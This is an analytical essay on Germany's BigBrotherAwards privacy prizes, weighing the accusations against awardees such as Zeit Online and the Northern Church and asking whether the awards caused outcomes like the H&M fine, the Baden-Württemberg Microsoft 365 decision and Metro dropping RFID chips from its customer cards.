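The jury accused Zeit Online of using large numbers of advertising trackers, including the Facebook Pixel, code that lets Facebook see who is visiting a page. It also accused Zeit Online of storing the participants' personal data, including their political opinions, on Google's servers, and of taking Google's money for the successor project, whose website also used trackers.

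Four days before the gala, Wegner announced the award himself on Zeit Online's editorial blog, "Glashaus" (glass house), accepting some of the criticism and rejecting the rest. Lisken writes that this did not break the embargo, which applied to journalists reporting on the awards and not to awardees. The situation was odd because Wegner was both, but the principle is fair. Wegner then came to Bielefeld, accepted the trophy and gave his view on stage, to long and respectful applause.

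His best argument was that the jury had looked only at the public pages of mycountrytalks.org. The new application, which handles the participants' answers, ran in small segments embedded in the partners' websites, and Zeit Online insisted that it took extreme care to collect as little data as possible. It also said that it had listened to Digitalcourage's earlier criticisms.

The day after the gala, padeluun added a note above the published speech. In it, he conceded that the jury had investigated only the public pages, reported that all the trackers there had since been disabled, and wrote that Wegner's statements "seem plausible". He also raised a new problem, that the partners' own websites might be full of trackers even if the embedded application was clean. The note ends, "The core message in my award speech remains unchanged."

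The accusation about Google's servers held up best. According to padeluun, Zeit employees including Wegner had told him that they used Google's office tools, and the note does not retract this. His conclusion from it is less certain. He argued that it would be naive to think the participants' data had not reached the NSA, because American law gave the agencies unlimited access to foreigners' data held by American companies. The law is very broad, but it sets some limits on whom the agencies may target and why, and he had no evidence about these particular data. His distrust of the Privacy Shield, the agreement meant to protect European data in the United States, proved well founded. The European Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, largely because of American surveillance law.

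The accusation about trackers on Zeit Online's own news pages also holds. The site's privacy statement, 79 pages long when printed, named the Facebook Pixel and about 30 trackers and services. According to padeluun, his browser also fetched content from about 140 different locations when he visited the site, but not all of them were necessarily tracking anyone, because pages also fetch pictures, fonts and videos from elsewhere.

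Nobody seems to have disputed that Google sponsored My Country Talks, but it is less clear whether the money did any harm. The speech lists what other publishers had received from Google, such as 700,000 euros for *Der Spiegel* and 109,000 for the left-wing daily *taz*, but it gives no figure for Zeit Online and no example of coverage that the sponsorship influenced. The speaker also admitted that at least three quarters of German media houses deserved the same award. Wegner could reasonably have asked why Zeit Online was chosen, and the reason may be that a friend was more likely to listen.

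That friendship also makes the case weaker evidence that the trophy works as an offer of dialogue. The two sides had been discussing the project since 2017, when readers first nominated it and Digitalcourage warned Zeit Online against using Google. A company without such a history would have had much less reason to trust its hosts. After the gala the two sides agreed to keep talking, and Lisken hoped they would reach tangible conclusions. Among the well-documented replies, that agreement and the disabled trackers come closest to a promise of change.

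The note of 9 June is also the closest the jury is known to have come to correcting a laudation. It was quick and candid, and it is at the top of the page, where readers will see it. But padeluun did not change the speech below it, so the accusation about trackers on mycountrytalks.org still omits the fact that he had checked only the public pages.

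## Judging the effect: press coverage and consequences

The jury cannot fine anyone or order a company to stop, so the awards depend on publicity. BigBrotherAwards (2025) selected 22 articles and two television items about the 2025 gala. Nine of the articles appeared in regional media, five on specialist sites for technology or data protection, and seven in national outlets, including *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and the Protestant news agency epd. The trade union ver.di published the remaining article.

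There are probably fewer separate stories than entries. *Die Glocke*, a regional newspaper, has four entries, and the daily *taz* has two with the same headline, presumably one article in print and online. But some regional entries stand for several newspapers. Both television items ran on *Lokalzeit*, the local news programme of the public broadcaster WDR.

Press interest fades quickly. Eleven articles appeared on the day of the gala, a Friday, ten more by the following Monday, and only one after that. The organisers probably drew up their list of articles within days, so it may miss later reports. The listed articles span only five days, which was too soon to tell whether an awardee had changed anything.

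Headline writers also favour familiar names. Half of the 22 headlines named the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, and none mentioned "bureaucracy reduction", the phrase that received an award that year. Heise's headline listed Amazon, although the workplace award went to two courts that had ruled for the company.

### How the press presents the awards

In 2026 two regional newspapers published the same headline and opening within three minutes of each other, so the text presumably came from a news agency. Tageblatt's *„BigBrotherAwards“ an Großnutzer von US-Technik vergeben* (2026) and Rhein-Zeitung's *«BigBrotherAwards» an Großnutzer von US-Technik vergeben* (2026) call the awards *umstritten* (disputed) and attribute the accusations to Digitalcourage. The opening does not explain who disputes the awards or why. The headline's description of the awardees as big users of American technology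 fits the Northern Protestant Church well but hardly applies to Dobrindt's tax number.

The *taz* distanced itself less from the award's wording. It reported in the headline of Bergt's article that Fielmann and Apollo had received an award "for stalkerware", without putting the word in quotation marks, and attributed it to the laudation only in the line below.

Awardees' answers are harder to find, partly because so many reports appear during the gala. The best exception in 2026 was *So antwortet die Nordkirche auf ihren Big Brother Award* (fxneumann, 2026), published on a blog about data protection in churches five days after the gala. fxneumann had asked the Northern Church for a comment. A spokeswoman replied that the award did not reflect the church's own assessment, and that the church had identified and documented the risks of Microsoft 365, switched off some functions and restricted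 others.

fxneumann could compare this with a 198-page file that someone had leaked to the blog in 2024. It contained the church's data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people whose data an organisation processes. The church had even persuaded its own data protection supervisors that it could use the software lawfully. Two problems stood out at the time. The EU might withdraw the decision that permits data transfers to the United States, and much was unclear about telemetry, the technical data that the software sends back to Microsoft.

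So the church had not simply ignored the risks. But Thilo Weichert, who gave the laudation, had also accused it of keeping the assessment from its own parishes, and the church's reply doesn't seem to answer that. In 2024 the church had refused to discuss the file with the blog, citing committee confidentiality. Readers learned far more from this late article than from the reports on the night of the awards.

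The organisers' account of their own influence spreads more easily. Two weeks after the 2026 gala, anubis told French readers that a number of cases had led to concrete sanctions, and linked to the organisers' list of successes. Three items on that list can be checked against other documents.

### The H&M fine

On 1 October 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the fashion chain H&M 35,258,707.95 euros. Two weeks earlier, the company had received the workplace award for spying on the staff of its customer centre in Nuremberg. Since at least 2014, managers there had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. They learned much of this in friendly "welcome back" talks after a holiday or sick leave. Up to 50 other managers could read some of the notes.

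According to the authority's own account, which the European Data Protection Board republished as *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for several hours in October 2019. The authority learned about the files from press reports, ordered H&M to freeze the network drive, examined about 60 gigabytes of data and questioned numerous witnesses.

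Reuters' *Germany fines H&M 35 million euros for data protection breaches* (2020) says that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had reported the inquiry into H&M in 2019, so it was at least eight months old when the company received the award. The jury knew about the inquiry, since its laudation, BigBrotherAwards' *Hennes & Mauritz (H&M)* (2020), cites the newspaper's first report, of 25 October 2019, and another article announcing that the authority had opened proceedings for a fine.

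The award is very unlikely to have affected the fine. An authority that has spent months on the evidence would be unlikely to base the amount on a speech given in Bielefeld two weeks before its decision. The organisers don't claim that the award had any effect. They write, correctly, that the fine came "two weeks after" it, but because the page is called "Success Story", most readers will assume the award led to the fine.

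The BigBrotherAwards also say they were "able to inform workers at H&M" about the data collection. But according to the laudation, it was mostly employees who informed the laudator. The leak had already exposed the files, and several employees showed the laudator the notes about themselves. The speech did make those employees' views public. The authority praised H&M's compensation payments as an unprecedented acknowledgement of responsibility, whereas the laudation reported that employees were angry that the team leaders who had spied on them would get the same 2,500 euros.

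### Microsoft 365 in Baden-Württemberg's schools

The organisers claim more influence over a decision about schools. In September 2020 the jury gave an award to Susanne Eisenmann, the education minister of Baden-Württemberg, for planning to run essential services of the state's digital school platform on Microsoft 365. The organisers say that the attention "soon led to other critical comments" and that the state's schools eventually had to do without the software.

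But the most important criticism came before the award. The ministry first asked the state's data protection authority (LfDI Baden-Württemberg) for its opinion in June 2018, according to the authority's chronology, *Zeitlicher Ablauf der Begleitung zum Projekt MS 365 im Rahmen der Bildungsplattform* (2021). In December 2019 the authority told the ministry that the flow of telemetry data had to stop. In February 2020 it offered to explain what else the impact assessment would need, but the ministry declined. The authority delivered a written opinion on 3 July 2020, more than two months before the award.

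Simon (2020) relied on this work in the laudation, *Minister of Education of Baden-Württemberg, Susanne Eisenmann*, quoting the authority's doubts about whether schools could use the software lawfully and its finding that the impact assessment had "methodological shortcomings". Simon also called on the minister to change course and build on free programs that many schools already used, such as the learning platform Moodle.

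Eisenmann kept to her plans. In BigBrotherAwards' *Kultusministerin ignoriert die Kritik an MS 365-Einführung* (2020), an update dated 1 October, the organisers complained that she had ignored the criticism and tried to present it as unfounded. The ministry opened a pilot project with selected schools on 30 November.

The pilot let the authority test the software itself, in a laboratory funded by the state parliament. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Kursorische, technisch-organisatorische Prüfung von Microsoft Office 365 im Rahmen des Pilotprojekts* (2021) records that even simple tests found connections to more than 250 hosts, or computers on the network. In its *Bildungsplattform BW* (2021), published in May, the authority concluded that the risks were unacceptably high, because the schools were legally responsible for the data but could not adequately trace what Microsoft did with them. Pupils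 could not avoid the system either, since they have to attend school.

This was advice, not a ban. The commissioner, Stefan Brink, did not rule out that schools could lawfully use another version under very different conditions. In April 2022 LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2022) announced that it would approach about 40 schools, consider each case individually and help them find alternatives. BornCity's *Data protection* (2022), an article on an IT blog, called this a ban, and the organisers describe it similarly, but the authority's procedure was more cautious.

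Others also pressed for the change. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg and several other organisations urged the government to expand its open-source services instead, in their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zur Verwendung von Cloud-Software in Schulen*. The European Court of Justice's judgment against the Privacy Shield also helped, since the authority relied on it in 2021 when it found no legal basis for some of the data transfers.

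The authority's tests probably mattered most. The award may have helped by telling parents and teachers about an argument that officials had mostly conducted in private. Simon complained that parents and teachers had access to neither the impact assessment nor the authority's response. The organisers are wrong to present the other criticism as a result of the award, because the criticism came first.

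### The chips in Metro's customer cards

The Metro case is the best evidence that the Bielefeld group changed a company's behaviour, though mainly through what it did after the award. In April 2003 the retailer Metro opened a "Future Store" in Rheinberg, a supermarket for testing RFID chips. These are small chips with an antenna, which a reader can identify by radio without contact or a line of sight.

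Metro received its award on 24 October 2003. The laudation, BigBrotherAwards' *Metro AG*, described a shop in which every yoghurt cup and sweater has its own number. It also warned that customer cards "can be fitted with RFIDs as well", which sounds like a warning about a possibility. The organisers' page on the 2003 awards now says Metro won for trying to smuggle chips into customer cards. But FoeBuD, as Digitalcourage was then called, seems to have found those chips only months later, so the page probably gives a reason that was not known at the time of the award.

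FoeBuD continued its campaign after the gala. In an ideas contest in November, it won 15,000 euros to develop a "Dataprivatizer", a device for detecting the chips, according to EDRi's *RFID-blocker wins German idea-contest* (2003). Early in 2004 it sponsored a visit to the store by Katherine Albrecht, the founder of the American consumer group CASPIAN. FoeBuD then tested the store's loyalty cards with a reader and found chips in them. It called a demonstration in Rheinberg for 28 February.

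Metro gave in before the demonstration took place. Its spokesman, Albrecht von Truchsess, said the company would use bar codes "because of protests by some groups" (Blau, 2004, *Metro Store bows to pressure from anti-RFID activists*). *German chain kills RFID plan* (2004) reports that Metro had given out about 10,000 of the cards and promised to replace them. Only 40 people came to the demonstration, according to *German revolt against RFID*, which credits them with an immediate success. Metro had already made its decision by then, so the demonstration can't have caused it, but the prospect of a protest, together with the discovery, very likely did.

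The spokesman's statement is strong evidence that critics changed Metro's mind, because companies rarely admit this. But it doesn't mention the award, and Metro kept the chips in its cards for four months after winning. The organisers' own update, BigBrotherAwards' *Metro*, links the company's "first consequences" to FoeBuD's examination of the technology. The award may have helped by giving journalists a reason to know who FoeBuD was.

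Metro also lost little by its concession, because it had little need for the use of chips that it gave up, even though that use had alarmed people most. According to Truchsess, the chip in the card only checked whether a customer was old enough to watch a DVD trailer, which a bar code could do just as well. The company went on testing chips on razor blades, cream cheese and shampoo, and planned to make 100 key suppliers attach them to pallets and packages after November.

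### Interior ministers and Palantir

Many awardees have changed nothing, and some have received another award. By Borchers's count, which includes ministers of the German states, Dobrindt was the 14th interior minister to receive an award when the jury named him in 2025. He received another in 2026. In 2012, the federal interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, and his counterpart in Saxony, Markus Ulbig, both received awards. EFF reports that police in Saxony had collected more than a million phone records, linked to some 55,000 identified subscribers, after a demonstration against a Nazi parade in Dresden.

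The number is less bad than it sounds, because Germany has 17 interior ministers at any time, one federal and 16 in the states, whose job includes proposing police powers. A privacy jury will always find candidates among them. Nobody can know what the ministers would have proposed without the awards, but there is no sign that an award to one minister deters the next.

The Palantir case is more telling because the awards concern the same product. In 2019 Peter Beuth, the interior minister of Hesse, received an award for buying police software from the American company Palantir for 0.01 euros, plus 600,000 euros for training. Borchers writes that Nancy Faeser, a Social Democrat, highly praised that award. Faeser later became federal interior minister and assembled a security package that included facial recognition. By 2025 Dobrindt was reviewing whether the Federal Criminal Police Office could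 use Palantir's Gotham software nationwide.

In 2023, between the two awards, the Federal Constitutional Court found Hesse's rules for this type of data analysis unconstitutional. Niekrenz (2025), in the laudation *Federal Minister of the Interior Alexander Dobrindt*, explains that the rules were unclear and allowed the police to use the analysis for offences that were not serious enough, and argues that Dobrindt's draft law disregarded the court's limits. If so, even a binding judgment did not settle the matter, and an award with no legal force could not reasonably be expected to do more.

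Ministers also have less reason than companies to fear this kind of criticism. Voters who want stricter policing may well think better of a minister whom privacy campaigners attack, and people whose data the police analyse cannot switch to a competitor as a company's customers might.

### Amazon and the courts

Amazon's logistics centre in Bad Hersfeld received an award in 2015 for clauses in its employment contracts and for storing health data in the United States. In 2017 the works council at another Amazon centre, in Winsen, complained to Lower Saxony's data protection authority about how the company measured the performance of its "pickers", the workers who collect goods from the shelves. The authority found that this seriously interfered with the workers' right to informational self-determination.

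Although a regulator had sided with the employees, Amazon won before the Administrative Court in Hanover, which, according to Borchers, held a hearing on the company's premises. The judges accepted that the measurements made "objective feedback" possible and that storing them permanently served the employees' interests. In a separate dispute over software that processes personnel data in the United States, the Federal Labour Court dismissed a complaint as inadmissible. In 2025 the jury gave the workplace award to both courts.

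Shame is the wrong way to challenge court judgments, although it makes sense to criticise them in public and the first one gives critics ample grounds. Judges are supposed to apply the law without regard to their popularity, and most people would be worried if a court changed its case law because of a satirical prize. A ruling that a complaint is inadmissible also reveals little about what the judges think of the surveillance. If the law allows such measurements, legislators are the ones who can change that.

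### What the organisers follow up

The organisers joke that they don't keep past awardees "under constant surveillance", but they have followed up on some of them. The H&M page links to three updates, all from the last three months of 2020. Other updates have little to do with privacy. BigBrotherAwards' *Ramsch reist jetzt teurer* (2026), filed under the 2024 awards, reports that from July 2026 the EU will charge a flat duty of 3 euros on parcels worth less than 150 euros, which will make orders from the online platforms Temu and Shein more expensive. European retailers had complained about cheap competition. The update doesn't credit the award with the change, and there is no reason to think the award contributed to it.

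These updates are a handy archive, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them. That would require following all the awardees and comparing them with similar companies and ministries that the jury never named. Otherwise people judge the awards by a few memorable successes and overlook the much larger number of cases in which nothing happened or something happened for other reasons.

The effect on public debate may be larger, but it is even harder to measure. Gerhart Baum, a former federal interior minister, said in BigBrotherAwards' *Opening Adress (2020)* that the awards had raised awareness and brought some issues to public attention for the first time, including loyalty cards and scoring (rating people by their data). Baum had supported the group since 1987, so his opinion is informed but not impartial. The organisers point out that they called for the break-up of Google in 2013,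 a year before politicians and journalists did, but this does not show that anybody got the idea from them.

### When shaming can work

The cases suggest that an award is more likely to have an effect when the awardee depends on its reputation, when its customers can leave, or when a regulator can act. The first two applied to Metro, which was trying to win shoppers over to a new technology and whose customers could shop elsewhere. Metro could also back down easily, which may have mattered as much as the other factors. H&M's employees were in a weaker position than its customers. The laudation describes call-centre workers as afraid to speak because they need the job, and in that case the regulator made the difference. In Baden-Württemberg, a minister under pressure to deliver a school platform put up with the criticism, but the regulator could continue testing.

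Two of the 2026 awards will test this. Fielmann and Apollo have competitors on the same high streets and sell many other products, so they could drop Meta's camera glasses without much trouble if enough customers objected. The Northern Church also depends on trust, and its members can leave. But according to fxneumann, a church law of May 2023 obliges every parish to use the common IT services and pay for its own licences, and the church wants to finish the changeover by the end of 2028. Even if the church leadership agreed with Weichert, it would have to persuade the synod to change the law, and reversing the changeover would cost more with each parish that had already switched.
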